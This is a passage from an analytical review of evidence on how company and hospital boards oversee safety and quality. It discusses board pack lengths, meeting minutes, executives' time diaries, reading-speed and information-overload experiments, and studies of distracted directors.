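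Some of the published links are probably due to chance. *Making a Difference in the Boardroom* (Stepnick, 2014) describes how the Governance Institute compared 95 board practices with American hospitals' scores for overall performance, recommended treatment and clinical outcomes, making 285 comparisons. The institute counted a result as significant if a difference that large had less than a one in ten chance of arising when the practice had no effect. Even if none of the practices mattered, about 28 comparisons would pass that test, roughly half of them in the favourable direction. The institute found 40 favourable results, covering 27 practices, so perhaps a third of those results were due to chance. Only two of the 27 practices had also appeared in its 2012 analysis, although the scores and the survey had changed somewhat since then.

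The institute also compared the practices with patients' ratings of their experience. Of the 24 practices that correlated with ratings, 16 correlated with worse ones. Stepnick writes that the institute does not believe these practices do harm. This is reasonable, but the favourable correlations come from the same method, so they are just as open to doubt.

### Where the 20 to 25 per cent rule comes from

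Hospital boards often hear that they should spend at least 20 or 25 per cent of their time on quality. Parand and colleagues write that the studies suggest time "should exceed 20–25%". The 20 per cent figure comes from Jha and Epstein, and the 25 per cent figure comes from Vaughn and colleagues.

Both figures are the points at which the researchers divided boards into two groups. This can show that boards above the dividing point did better on average than those below it, but not that the point is a threshold. Suppose that four equal groups of boards spend 5, 15, 25 and 35 per cent of their time on quality, and that their hospitals score 70, 72, 74 and 76. The score rises steadily, with no threshold. Dividing the boards at 20 per cent gives averages of 71 and 75, a gap of four points. Dividing them at 10 or 30 per cent gives the same gap, so any of the three figures could become a rule of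 thumb.

Researchers would have to measure time more precisely to find out whether there is a threshold at which patient outcomes suddenly improve or after which they level off. Chairs' estimates are too rough for that. The 20 and 25 per cent versions of the rule differ by only nine minutes in a three-hour meeting.

Boards that spend very little time on quality tend to oversee worse hospitals, so a low share of time is a reason to look more closely at a board. The data do not show that a board would save lives by raising its share from 15 to 25 per cent, or that a board at 25 per cent is doing enough.

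Several well-regarded hospitals have adopted the rule anyway. Stepnick interviewed leaders at four organisations with high scores. Mary Greeley Medical Center in Iowa requires its board to spend at least 25 per cent of meeting time on quality and monitors whether it does. Mission Health in North Carolina has the same figure as its target, and the board of Main Line Health, near Philadelphia, typically reaches it. Because the study included only organisations that did well, and some low-scoring hospitals may have the same policy, the interviews can't show whether it helps.

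Mary Greeley's other habits may matter more than its percentage. Its board spends little or no meeting time on presentations. Members read the data in advance and ask only about what is unclear or worrying, which leaves most of the meeting for discussion. This depends on members getting the papers early enough and reading them. In Stepnick's comparison, 100 per cent of the highest-scoring hospitals and 97.5 per cent of the lowest-scoring said their boards received important material in time to prepare. Directors in other industries complain about late papers far more often, so the hospitals' answers may be too favourable.

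### What newer surveys add

Experts have since put more effort into defining what a hospital board should do than into testing whether it works. In 2018 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, published a framework for how boards should oversee quality. Daley Ullem, Gandhi and colleagues (2018) report in *Research Summary* that they developed it by reviewing the research, interviewing more than 50 experts, asking a group of experts to rank the most important processes and then holding a meeting to refine the result. The framework is therefore informed opinion, and the IHI team hoped that later researchers would test it.

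Daley Ullem and colleagues found that guides and training programmes often treated time spent on quality as a measure of how engaged a board was. They acknowledged that neither of the two main American studies proved that board oversight causes better care, but still thought the studies made a clear case for boards to be engaged. Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013) reviewed 122 papers in *Hospital Board Oversight of Quality and Patient Safety* and were more cautious, calling the field "relatively inchoate", which fits the evidence better.

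Recent surveys show that boards look at safety data, but contain less information about how much time boards spend on it. The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveyed the chief executives of 1,059 hospitals and health systems between August and December 2024. In the summary by AHA (2026), 91 per cent reported that their boards used indicators of clinical quality and 89 per cent reported that they used indicators of patient safety. Nearly half of health system boards said their members spent more time on board work than three years earlier. This covers all board work, as do the rising hours that company directors report, so the extra time may have gone to finance or mergers.

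The pandemic appears to have set boards back. When the Governance Institute asked boards to rate their own performance in 2023, scores fell in all nine areas of responsibility, with financial oversight ranked first and quality oversight sixth. Three years later, the institute reported that boards spend less than 10 per cent of meeting time on educating directors and that about 70 per cent do not require continuing education. It also warned, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit health systems are falling short on governance capabilities, report warns* (2026), that boards without the expertise they need tend to concentrate too much on finance. The institute sells education to boards, so it has an interest in finding that they need more. None of these newer figures measures the share of meeting time spent on quality, so the estimate of about a fifth still depends on surveys from before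 2011.

### From the quality committee to the full board

Surveys of full board meetings miss much of the work on quality, because many hospitals leave the detail to a quality committee. Jha and Epstein found such a committee at 59 per cent of hospitals, and Prybil and colleagues found a standing committee for quality and safety at 88 per cent of health systems. At Main Line Health, the committee meets six times a year for two and a half to three hours, or 15 to 18 hours a year. That is at least twice what a typical full board would spend on quality at 41 minutes a meeting. Committee members review individual indicators and hear from the doctors and nurses involved. Once committee meetings are included, Main Line's board members spend nearly half of their meeting time on quality and safety.

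Delegating this much to a quality committee is probably good for patients, and hospitals with such committees had better results in both Jha and Epstein's study and Jiang's. But it concentrates knowledge in a few people. At Mary Greeley, two of the five board members sit on the quality council. The other three receive its minutes and a summary dashboard with a short commentary.

How boards use those minutes depends on the agenda. Many boards use a consent agenda, a list of routine items that they approve together in one vote. They discuss an item only if a member asks to remove it from the list. Trustee advises boards to put more items on the consent agenda to leave time for strategy. This seems to work. In its 2023 survey, the Governance Institute found that boards with a consent agenda were more likely to spend at least 40 per cent of their meetings actively discussing strategic priorities.

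Committee minutes are an obvious candidate for the consent agenda. Suppose a quality committee spends an hour on a rise in infections after surgery. Some members doubt the surgeons' explanation, but the committee accepts a plan to retrain staff. The minutes record that members "reviewed infection rates and noted the action plan". The board secretary puts them on the consent agenda with the building committee's minutes and a lease renewal, and the board approves everything in under a minute. Directors who were not on the committee have formally accepted its work without learning that some members had doubts.

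This board would look attentive in a survey, because its chair could truthfully report a quality committee and a quality item on every agenda, two of the practices that researchers have linked to better care. It is unclear how often hospital boards deal with serious safety problems in this way. A director can ask for a discussion, but one who has read only the minutes has little reason to. Main Line Health partly addresses this problem by expecting every board member to attend the quality committee at least once a year, and the chair enforces this.

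## What board packs, minutes and executives' diaries record

Board packs, minutes and time diaries are written at the time, so they don't depend on directors' memories as surveys do. The best collection of such records on boards is the more than 29,000 documents behind ASIC's 2019 review of seven large Australian financial firms. The regulator used its legal powers to demand them, so the firms could not hand over only their best papers, and it interviewed 60 directors and executives about the practices it found. The firms' risk committees had hundreds of pages to read for each meeting and a few hours to discuss them. Their minutes showed signs of scrutiny on fewer than a third of the items they had to decide.

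The review covered the country's four largest banks and three insurance and investment companies. A public inquiry had just exposed serious misconduct in the industry, so the review describes firms with known problems in an unusually busy period. It dealt mainly with compliance with the law. In *Launch of ASIC’s report on director and officer oversight of non-financial risk*, a speech to company directors, the regulator's chair said that companies already managed safety risk well (Shipton, 2019). If so, the findings may make oversight of physical safety look worse than it is, but the review did not test this.

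### Pages, papers and hours

Across six firms, the average pack for a risk committee meeting was 293 pages long. Without one firm that averaged 703 pages, the mean is 211. Packs contained an average of 10 to 43 separate papers, depending on the firm.

Firms commonly held committee and full board meetings on consecutive days, so directors had several packs to read at once. One experienced chair, who was already trying to shorten the packs, thought 130 pages would have been enough for one such round of meetings, instead of 900. This was the chair's opinion, and ASIC did not check whether a 130-page version would have kept everything important.

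The firms had their own guidelines on length, but papers often far exceeded them. ASIC took this as a sign that chairs were paying too little attention to what managers sent them, and it doubted that a strict page limit would solve the problem. Some packs were so dense that ASIC could not tell whether managers had written them to inform directors or to avoid deciding what to leave out.

ICAEW found a similar motive in Britain in the same year. It interviewed non-executive directors, company secretaries and executives in financial services, as well as firms that supply software for board papers. Some executives sent the board unfiltered data because it reassured them that they were not hiding anything. ICAEW called this "unhelpful and dangerous", since directors then lose sight of the larger picture. Some directors, however, had asked for unfiltered data.

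British board packs were often a thousand pages or more, and papers for audit and risk committees were usually 300 to 400 pages. ICAEW does not give the number of interviews behind these figures, but the committee figure is close to what the Australian regulator found by counting pages. Directors normally had about a week to read the papers and sometimes only a weekend. A thousand pages in a week is 143 pages a day, and many directors sit on several boards. ICAEW's interviewees thought four boards were the most a director in financial services could manage.

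Much of the growth in British packs came from regulation and technology rather than from what directors needed. ICAEW traces it to the Bribery Act of 2010 and to rules introduced in 2016 that made senior people in finance personally responsible for failures in their area. It also blames the switch to electronic papers. When packs were printed and bound, an executive might have hesitated to send a director a thousand pages, and nobody could add a paper after the deadline.

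The risk committees that ASIC reviewed met between four and 12 times a year in 2017 and 2018, for a total of roughly 10 to 37 hours a year, which ASIC called modest. A three-hour meeting would allow 18 minutes for each paper if there were 10, and about four minutes if there were 43, including the manager's introduction. Some firms also held extra board meetings to deal with urgent problems, so the committee hours understate the time their directors spent on risk.

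Committees that met about once a month discussed a wider range of new problems than those that met less often. Firms largely set the agendas of the less frequent committees at the start of the year, and these agendas varied little between meetings. Safety problems that appear later in the year may be hard to add.

### What the committees did with the papers

Each firm's board had approved a statement of its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it was willing to accept. Most of these statements included measures to show when the firm had exceeded its compliance limits. At one firm in September 2018, 62 per cent of the measures for non-financial risks were over the limit or close to it, compared with 6 per cent of those for financial risks. One non-financial risk had stayed over its limit for 30 months.

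ASIC concluded that boards had tacitly accepted these breaches. A director who knows that a risk is over its limit and lets it stay there for two years has failed to act on a warning, rather than missed it in a long pack. Shorter packs and longer meetings would help only if the board was also prepared to make managers fix the problem or stop the activity that caused it.

The interviews also produced direct evidence of how well board members understood compliance measures, which is rare in research on boards. At two firms, ASIC found board members who could not explain the measures in their own risk statement, or who understood them inconsistently. In another case, the chief risk officer doubted that a measure was accurate and suggested that the firm would drop it, while the chair of the risk committee defended it and suggested that there were no plans to drop it. These are only a few cases,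 but they show that a board can approve a measure and receive reports on it without its members understanding what it measures.

For its review, ASIC read the risk committees' minutes for 2018 and looked for signs of active oversight, such as a question to managers or a request for more work. It found such signs for 29 per cent of the items that needed a decision and 32 per cent of those that did not.

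The minutes recorded 38 specific challenges on items for decision and 317 on other items, so nearly nine in ten challenges were on items that did not need the committee's approval. This is probably because a similar share of all items did not need approval. Directors were more likely to demand further work or changes when they challenged a proposal than when they discussed an item for information.

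A figure of 29 per cent is not necessarily low, because a committee that renews its own charter or approves a routine policy may have nothing to ask. It would matter much more if directors had approved the riskiest proposals without a question. But the figure covers both important and trivial decisions, so it doesn't show whether the committees focused their questions on the riskiest ones.

### What brief minutes can and cannot prove

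Minutes are good evidence of what a board formally decided. At one meeting covered by the Australian review, managers asked the board to ratify three actions they had taken without the required approval. According to the minutes, the board "expressed concern" each time and then ratified all three. Fuller minutes might have shown that directors were angrier than this, but the decisions would have been the same, so ASIC could reasonably criticise the board on this evidence.

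Brief minutes are poor evidence that something did not happen. "The committee noted the report on valve tests" could describe forty minutes of hard questions or no questions at all. The true share of decisions that directors questioned could therefore be much higher than 29 per cent.

The secretary's note-taking habits also affect the count. The 2018 minutes contained more active oversight of non-financial risks than of financial ones, although the firms managed their financial risks much better. ASIC thought directors might have been paying more attention to non-financial risks, but also that the firms might have deliberately recorded directors' questions about them. Canada's regulator expects the minutes of financial institutions to show that directors challenge management effectively, and firms there now document challenges more rigorously. This expectation may well encourage directors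 to ask more questions, but it also makes minutes less useful to outsiders, who cannot tell whether a board is asking more questions or its secretary is recording more of them.

Detailed minutes are much more informative. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study, published in a journal in 2013, covers 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at Israeli companies whose minutes recorded what each person said. The minutes averaged 14 pages for a board meeting and about 10 for a committee meeting. These boards look passive, since in the 2011 working paper they disagreed with the chief executive on about 3 per cent of votes and took an initiative of their own on 8 per cent of the issues they discussed.

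Yet in 63 per cent of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or asked for more information. The board seems more active when one counts meetings rather than issues because each meeting covered about six issues. If a board acted on 15 per cent of issues, chosen at random, it would act at least once in 62 per cent of six-issue meetings.

By the same arithmetic, if directors on the Australian committees show some sign of scrutiny on 29 per cent of items, about 97 per cent of ten-item meetings will contain at least one sign. A rule requiring one recorded challenge per meeting would therefore do little to identify weak boards. The 29 per cent is not directly comparable with the Israeli figures, because ASIC counted any question to management, while Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted only requests for further information or an update.

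Even detailed minutes leave out what happens outside the boardroom. Directors in the Australian review valued board dinners, site visits and small meetings held before the formal one. One of ICAEW's interviewees talks to staff two levels below the board to find out what is going on. A director may well first hear about a safety problem in this way, and the minutes will not show it. But minutes can also reveal things that companies keep from the public. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found from minutes that boards had forced out at least two chief executives, which nothing in the public record would have shown.

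### How much of the agenda needs a decision

Less than 2 per cent of the agenda items sent to the boards of NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals, needed a decision. The figure comes from a study of more than 1,000 board papers, which the health-service magazine HSJ reported in *Board meetings take few decisions, report finds*.

In the Israeli study, by contrast, 1,422 of 2,459 items (58 per cent) ended in a decision. Boards may work differently in the two countries, but the gap is so large that the definitions of a decision probably differ too. A researcher who counts approving a routine report as a decision will get a much higher figure than one who counts only choices about what the organisation should do. The 2 per cent figure alone is therefore weak evidence that hospital boards decide almost nothing.

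Directors who mostly receive papers for information may get used to skimming them, and then skim the rare safety paper that needs their approval. Agendas and cover sheets can reduce this risk by clearly marking which items need a decision, though none of these studies tested whether directors read marked items more carefully.

Another study of NHS minutes, *The clinical content of NHS trust board meetings* (2008), measured how much boards talked about patient care. Researchers scored the minutes of 60 randomly chosen trusts and found that clinical content ranged from 2 to 30 per cent. They used some of these minutes to form hypotheses about why it varied, then tested the hypotheses on a year of minutes from 24 trusts.

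Boards whose minutes had more clinical content tended to connect finance and other subjects to clinical issues. Their non-executive directors could question executives openly, they accepted questions from the public, and their minutes contained fewer acronyms. These differences are plausible, but a secretary who writes clear, full minutes would also make a board look more open and more clinical. The researchers called for more work on the method and did not know whether more clinical content improved care.

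American chairs and chief executives reported spending roughly a fifth of board time on quality. This falls within the English range, but the English researchers counted items rather than time spent in discussion. If one board's minutes can have fifteen times as much clinical content as another's, some boards may hardly discuss patients, even though the typical figure is a fifth.

### What hospital boards receive

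In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, Brown (2019) looked at a year of board and quality committee papers from each of eight Australian public hospital organisations. Brown also interviewed 39 people and watched one quality committee meeting at each organisation. The meetings lasted between 50 and 120 minutes.

Six of the eight organisations included the number of serious incidents in dashboards for the board or its quality committee, but only three included it in the full board's main dashboard. Seven included medication errors in at least one dashboard, but only three did so in the main one. Directors who relied on the main dashboard would often have missed figures that their colleagues on the committee had seen.

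Within each state, the health department sent every organisation equivalent reports on patients' experience, in the same format, so differences in what boards and committees received came entirely from what managers chose to send. Five organisations passed the whole report to the board or committee, and four of those added a paper summarising the issues and what managers were doing about them. Two reduced the report to one or a few numbers, which the government also used to judge their performance, and one passed on nothing.

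Seven organisations had a separate report on incidents. Four of them included a written analysis of the data, and only two identified what action to take. None compared its figures with those of other hospitals. Three showed the limits within which a figure normally varies, which help a director to tell a real change from chance. Without those limits, a red warning on a chart may mean very little. Brown also found that directors could get used to red warnings when managers set unrealistic targets.

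One pack illustrates these problems, though it comes from a small committee with two board members. TFHD's *2021-05-13 Board Quality Committee Meeting* (2021) is a 48-page pack from Tahoe Forest Hospital District in California.

| Pages | Contents | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Cover, contents list and agenda | 4 |
| 5–9 | Draft minutes of the February meeting | 5 |
| 10–11 | Summary from the patient and family advisory council | 2 |
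| 12 | Progress report on a safety culture programme | 1 |
| 13–48 | Published guidance on how boards should oversee quality | 36 |

Three-quarters of the pack is a general guidance framework that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement published in 2018. In February the committee had already discussed an assessment based on this framework. Only three pages are new reports about the hospital. According to the progress report, the hospital is fully ready for its next validation in all five parts of the safety programme, and 90 per cent of employees answered a survey, against a target of 85 per cent. None of the three pages contains a count of infections, falls or medication errors.

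The hospital's directors may still have seen such figures. According to the February minutes, the risk manager presents cases to the board, and the hospital also has a dashboard. But the length of the committee's pack is a very poor measure of its attention, because a member could have read everything new about the hospital in ten minutes.

The agenda gives no times for individual items, and the minutes do not show how the committee divided its time. The February meeting lasted 91 minutes (12:02 to 1:33 pm) and had six main items, an average of about 15 minutes each. A patient representative asked whether better cleaning would lower infection rates, and the chief medical officer replied that infections other than flu had not fallen. The minutes record no follow-up question, though the clerk may have left one out.

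Some hospitals do publish times for agenda items. El Camino Health's *Special Joint Meeting to Conduct a Study Session* (2019), from another Californian hospital, allots 25 minutes to the state of the organisation and its quality plan, 25 minutes to reactions to the reading material and 89 minutes to the board's role in quality and safety. Each participant was to offer one question or reaction to the reading, and the 25 minutes would allow 100 seconds each if fifteen people took part.

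This was a training session, so it shows little about how the board makes decisions. It does show that allotted times are only plans. The agenda has the last discussion ending at 8:29 pm and the meeting closing at 9:14 pm, while the slides put the close at 8:30 pm. A researcher who wants to know how long a board discussed a safety item needs a recording or an observer who timed the discussion.

### Chief executives' diaries

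Chief executives usually consider a proposal before the board does, and they work full-time, so they might have more time for the evidence. Porter and Nohria (2018), in *How CEOs Manage Time*, followed 27 heads of large companies for 13 weeks each. Executive assistants recorded the time in 15-minute units, according to Fortune (2018), and the companies' annual revenue averaged $13.1 billion. The 60,000 hours of data include nights and weekends. At the average of 62.5 working hours a week, about 22,000 of them were work.

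The executives spent 72 per cent of their work time in meetings, averaging 37 a week (Associations Now, 2018). That comes to 45 hours a week, or about 73 minutes a meeting. They worked alone for the other 28 per cent, or 17.5 hours a week, according to Citizen Digital's *How successful CEOs manage their time*.

The 17.5 hours a week that executives spent alone are an upper limit on their solitary reading, and probably a generous one, because they may have spent some of that time answering e-mail, preparing speeches or thinking about other problems. Most of the time alone came in blocks of an hour or less, which leaves under nine hours a week in blocks long enough to follow a complicated technical argument from beginning to end.

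Chief executives may not need to read everything, because they can question the engineers directly. Some of the 45 hours of meetings could have given them a better understanding of a risk than a report would. The diaries cannot show how often this happened, or whether the executives had read the evidence before the meetings.

The executives had more control over their time than these figures suggest. They admitted to the researchers that they could often cut one-hour meetings to 30 or even 15 minutes. Taking 15 minutes off each of 37 meetings would free about nine hours a week, about half the time they already spent alone, though they might not use it to read safety evidence.

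The 27 chief executives were a small and unusual sample. All had attended a Harvard Business School workshop for people new to the job, according to MGMA, an association for managers of medical practices. People who have recently taken over a large company may spend more time meeting staff and customers than those who have been in the job for years. An assistant may also know that a chief executive was alone but not what they were reading.

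Bandiera, Prat and colleagues covered 1,114 chief executives, far more than Porter and Nohria's 27, but for only one working week each instead of 13. This affects how well each study would record rare decisions. If every chief executive made one major safety decision a year, and these decisions were spread evenly over the calendar, the one-week diaries would record the decision for about 21 of the 1,114 executives, and the 13-week diaries would record it for about seven of the 27. The larger study would include more such decisions, but the smaller one would be more likely to also record the weeks of preparation before them.

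Neither team set out to measure time spent on safety. The 45 hours in meetings and 17.5 hours spent alone cover all subjects, but Porter and Nohria also recorded what the executives were focusing on, so it might be possible to pick out the hours that concerned safety. A study of safety approvals would need to start with the date of a decision and work backwards through the executive's diary, noting which documents the executive opened and for how long.

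## Experiments on information overload and studies of distracted directors

In experiments, adults read ordinary non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, but people who have to remember a text often read at less than half that speed. Other experimenters have varied how much information people get before a decision, and have often found that more information led to worse decisions. None of these experiments used real boards. Economists have studied boards more directly by looking at what happens to a company when an outside event, such as an illness, distracts a director.

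### Reading speed and comprehension

The figure of 238 words a minute comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined the results of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Psychologists had often treated 300 as normal, partly because of a much-repeated table of ten skilled readers, probably students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At 238 words a minute, a person reads 14,280 words in an hour. Board Intelligence's assumption of 30 pages an hour would match this speed if each page held about 476 words.

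Most of the participants were university students, and they usually had to answer only easy questions afterwards. Directors are much older. *How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) found that half of the independent directors in its sample of large American companies were 62 or over. Healthy readers start to slow down sometime after 60 to 65, although long practice with board papers may partly make up for this.

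Harder texts also take longer to read. In an experiment by Britton and colleagues that Brysbaert describes, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. Longer words explain part of the gap. To predict the speed for an English text, Brysbaert multiplies 238 by 4.6, the average number of letters in a non-fiction word, and divides by the average for that text. The most difficult passages averaged 5.4 letters a word, so the formula predicts 203 words a minute, which is faster than people read them. The formula also leaves out what the reader already knows, so it would probably overestimate how fast a director with no engineering training can read a report on relief valves.

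People read far more slowly when they have to remember the text. In an experiment by Dirix and colleagues, participants read texts at 189 words a minute but studied similar ones at 54. In other studies that Brysbaert collected, studying speeds ranged from 39 to 171 words a minute. The slowest readers were students studying textbook chapters at home on physiology and on how the body processes drugs. They took an average of 3.2 hours to study 7,500 words.

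An approver's task is between ordinary reading and studying. Directors can keep the papers open during the meeting, so they don't need to memorise them, but they have to understand the risk well enough to vote on it, which is harder than answering a few easy questions. For a technical safety paper, a speed between 54 and 182 words a minute seems more realistic than 238. This range is a judgement based on experiments with students, and an engineer on the board might well read faster.

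Slower reading helps only if the reader uses the time well. In 1931, Greene had students study 2,500-word psychology texts. Students who read as fast as possible covered 212 words a minute and remembered less than those who read carefully at 122 words a minute. A third group read carefully and took notes, which slowed them to 104 words a minute, but they did no better than the careful readers who took none.

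Hyönä and colleagues instead let people choose how to read, tracked their eye movements and asked them to write a summary. Those who read slowly from beginning to end, at 133 words a minute, wrote the worst summaries, scoring 66 per cent. Those who read straight through at 231 words a minute scored 77 per cent. The best group read at about 130 words a minute, kept going back to headings and to places where the author introduced or summed up a topic, and scored 83 per cent. The slow readers chose their own pace, so they may have been weaker readers to begin with. Still, two groups that read at almost the same speed differed by 17 percentage points, so a director's reading time alone is a poor guide to what the director understood.

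Where people read also affects how long they take. Daniel and Woody gave 298 students a textbook chapter, which took 34 minutes to read in a laboratory under observation and 69 minutes at home. The two groups did equally well in a quiz, but the comparison is not exact because the home readers took it later. Some of the hours that directors report reading at home probably go on interruptions and stray thoughts. In another experiment in Brysbaert's review, people reading difficult texts said their minds had wandered during 42 per cent of the sentences they were asked about.

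A director who cannot read everything can skim. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research behind speed-reading courses and found that people who read faster than normal understand less. Skimming can be two to four times faster than ordinary reading, and Rayner and colleagues consider it an effective way to find a specific piece of information. It can therefore help a director who has heard that a valve failed its test to find the page quickly, but it is much less useful to one who doesn't know that there is a failure to look for.

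### When more information makes decisions worse

In *Human Information Processing* (1967), Schroder, Driver and Streufert argued that people handle information better as they get more of it, up to a point, and worse after that. Decision quality plotted against the amount of information therefore forms an upside-down U. Nobody decides well with almost no evidence, so the initial improvement is easy to accept. It is more surprising that decisions get worse with too much information, since people could in principle ignore whatever they don't need.

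The curve can arise, for example, if a director has time to read only 100 pages and picks them at random. A longer pack is more likely to contain the one page that describes a serious fault, but the director is less likely to read that page.

| Pages in the pack | Chance that the page is in the pack | Share of the pack read | Chance that the director sees the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
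| 100 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 300 | 95% | 33% | 32% |

The best length here is 100 pages only because the director has time to read that many. A director with three times as much time would do best with the 300-page pack, and so would one whose summary pointed to the right page.

Participants in the overload experiments could usually look at everything they received, but they had to combine it into a single judgement. Many of the experiments come from accounting, where researchers show people financial figures and ask which companies are heading for bankruptcy.

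Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, used a task of this kind to examine how the amount of information affected the quality of people's decisions and how many of the available items, or cues, they used. The number of cues used matters because someone given twice as many figures may still base the decision on the same few, or be distracted by the rest. Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) list the experiment among several in which overload led to worse decisions. Eppler and Mengis cite it as evidence for the curve in their widely cited 2004 review of overload research.

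*Information dimension, information overload and decision quality* (1999), a meta-analysis of 31 bankruptcy-prediction experiments, describes earlier results on information load as inconsistent. It separates the diversity of the information, meaning how many different kinds of facts people receive, from its repetitiveness, and finds that increasing either made decisions worse. This supports the view that decision quality falls when people receive too much information. It does not show that quality first rises as information increases, perhaps because even the participants with the least information already had enough.

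The result on repetition is useful for anyone who prepares board papers, because the same risk may appear in the chief executive's report, the risk report and committee minutes. A company secretary can cut the duplicates without losing any evidence, but cutting operational detail would lose some.

Time pressure may explain some of the inconsistency. Hahn, Lawson and Lee reported in 1992 that more information led to better decisions when participants were not under time pressure. Under time pressure, more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse. A director with a week's notice may not feel rushed, but one who has only four hours free for reading that week is closer to the position of the participants under time pressure.

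In accounting experiments, people given more information tend to take longer and feel more overloaded, and their accuracy tends to fall once the amount passes some threshold. Most of these experiments have found no clear effect on confidence. Directors who complain that a board pack is too long may therefore be just as sure of their conclusions, even if those conclusions are less reliable.

Expertise changes how much information a person needs. *The effect of stage of development and financial health on auditor decision* (1999) examined how auditors judge whether a company can stay in business. The more accurate auditors looked at fewer items, concentrated more on whether the company could pay its bills, and turned to non-financial information earlier. They probably needed less information because they knew what to look for, and giving a novice the same few items would not provide that knowledge.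 The more accurate auditors may instead have done well because they avoided overload.

These experiments make it plausible that an overlong pack harms a board's judgement, and not only because pages go unread. They cannot show how many pages are too many for a board, partly because most participants worked alone. Directors can divide the reading and compare notes, which should let a board handle more, but the board can also lose information if each director assumes that someone else has read a difficult paper.

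### Whether part-time boards can monitor at all

Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016), in *Are boards designed to fail?*, apply the idea of limited processing to whole boards, which they treat as groups that have to obtain, process and share information. If any of these steps fails, the board can miss a problem even when its directors are capable and honest. For instance, a manager may never report a failed test, the directors may not understand the result, or one director may understand it but not tell the others.

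*Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*, an FM magazine article by members of the research team, describes their review of almost 300 articles, which identified ten barriers to monitoring. Some concern the individual director, some the board as a group and some the company. IEDP's *Barriers to Corporate Governance* gives board size and company complexity as examples. A large board has more people to do the reading, but they find it harder to share what they learn. Directors of a complex company each have more to understand.

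This differs from the common complaint that directors are lazy or too close to management. Aguilera, one of the team, says in Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* that the team does not think boards are "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent". If they are right, replacing directors would achieve little, because new ones would get the same packs and the same few days to read them.

The theory fits the earlier estimates that directors spend far less time on an average pack than they would need to read it. But a list of ten barriers is hard to test, since almost any failure by a board will match at least one of them. The list also doesn't show how much each barrier matters.

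One reply is that a board that cannot monitor everything a company does may still be able to examine one proposal properly. Conversable Economist (2016), discussing the theory, asks whether it is plausible to expect boards to monitor the daily operations of large companies. Approving the restart of one plant is a much smaller task. Directors know the subject and the date in advance, and can postpone the decision if the papers are inadequate.

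Some management researchers also argue that a board may need only one or two effective monitors, provided they are independent, understand the subject, have the time and want to do the work. The quality committees of hospital boards are meant to operate this way. This approach depends on the other directors listening to those who have done the reading, which the barriers to sharing information make less certain.

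In economists' tests, companies seem to do worse when their directors stop paying attention. This is also evidence against the view that boards can process too little information for their monitoring to make a difference.

### What happens when directors are distracted

The first studies called directors with three or more board seats "busy" and compared companies that had many such directors with companies that had few. The results conflicted. *Going Overboard?* attributes the disagreement to differences in samples and methods, and finds that, on balance, companies with busy boards perform worse. But it also finds that the conclusions change dramatically when researchers allow for lasting differences between companies. Seat counts are also a flawed measure because talented directors receive more invitations, so a busy director may be an unusually good one.

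A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an event that takes up some directors' time for reasons unrelated to the company under study. *Distracted directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) used the deaths of directors and chief executives. When a committee member dies, the surviving members have more work. Some of them also sit on the board of a second company, where nobody has died but a director now has less time.

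Falato and colleagues found that share prices fell at these second companies where the shared director's committee workload had increased, but not where it hadn't. If investors had simply been reacting to bad news about the affected board, prices should have fallen in both groups. The fall was larger if the director was already busy, had an important role on the second board or was more independent. The data cover companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, from 1988 onwards, according to *Distracted Directors* (Sanders, 2015), a summary for investment professionals.

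However, share prices reflect what investors expect, not what directors do. The explanation holds only if investors noticed a committee change at a different company and decided that it mattered.

Masulis and Zhang examined directors' behaviour as well as company results. They also used the S&P 1500, from 2000 to 2013, but looked at a wider range of distractions. Some were personal, such as a serious illness or a major award. Others were events at another company where the director had an important role, such as a takeover, a new chief executive or a fall in the share price. They counted a director as distracted if such events covered at least half of the company's financial year, or a quarter of it for an illness or injury. By this definition, about 22 per cent of independent directors were distracted in a typical year.

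Masulis and Zhang compared the same directors and the same companies in years with and without a distraction. For some tests, they also matched companies with a distracted director to similar companies without one.

| Measure | Change linked to distraction | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a director misses at least a quarter of board meetings | Up 1.2 percentage points | 2.4% |
| Profit as a share of assets, with one director in nine distracted | Down about 0.5 percentage points | 15.7% |
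| Market value relative to assets, with one director in nine distracted | Down about 2% | 1.69 |
| Share-price reaction to an acquisition, with about one more distracted director | Down about 0.5 percentage points | 0.58% |

Masulis and Zhang report a 3.8 per cent fall in market value, but this is a percentage of the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio itself falls by about 2 per cent.

Distraction greatly increases absence relative to the usual rate, but only about one distracted director in 80 misses a quarter of the meetings because of it. Most of the others still attend most meetings, so if distraction harms the company, much of the harm probably comes from directors who attend but have prepared less, which an attendance record would not show.

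The result on acquisitions is the most relevant to approvals, because directors have to review a large set of legal and financial documents before they vote. Masulis and Zhang studied 2,659 completed deals. The buyer's share price reacted less favourably when more of its independent directors had been distracted in the previous year. The effect came mainly from directors who had been through an acquisition at some company in the previous five years. Distraction among the others had no statistically significant effect.

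Accounting quality was also worse when members of the audit committee were distracted, while distraction among other independent directors mattered less. The practical effect seems to have been small, though. When the share of distracted independent directors rose from none to a third, the estimated probability of fraud rose from 41.99 to 42.29 per cent. (The starting figure is so high because researchers had built the sample around companies with accounting problems and matched comparison companies.) Of all the outcomes in the study, fraud is the most like a hidden safety problem, since directors ought to discover it and managers may want to conceal it.

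### How far to trust the results, and what they say about safety

The main worry about Masulis and Zhang's design is that distracted directors may differ from others in ways besides being distracted. About seven in ten cases of distraction included a fall in another company's share price relative to its industry. A director of a struggling company may be a poor director who would also do badly elsewhere. A recession could also hurt both companies at once.

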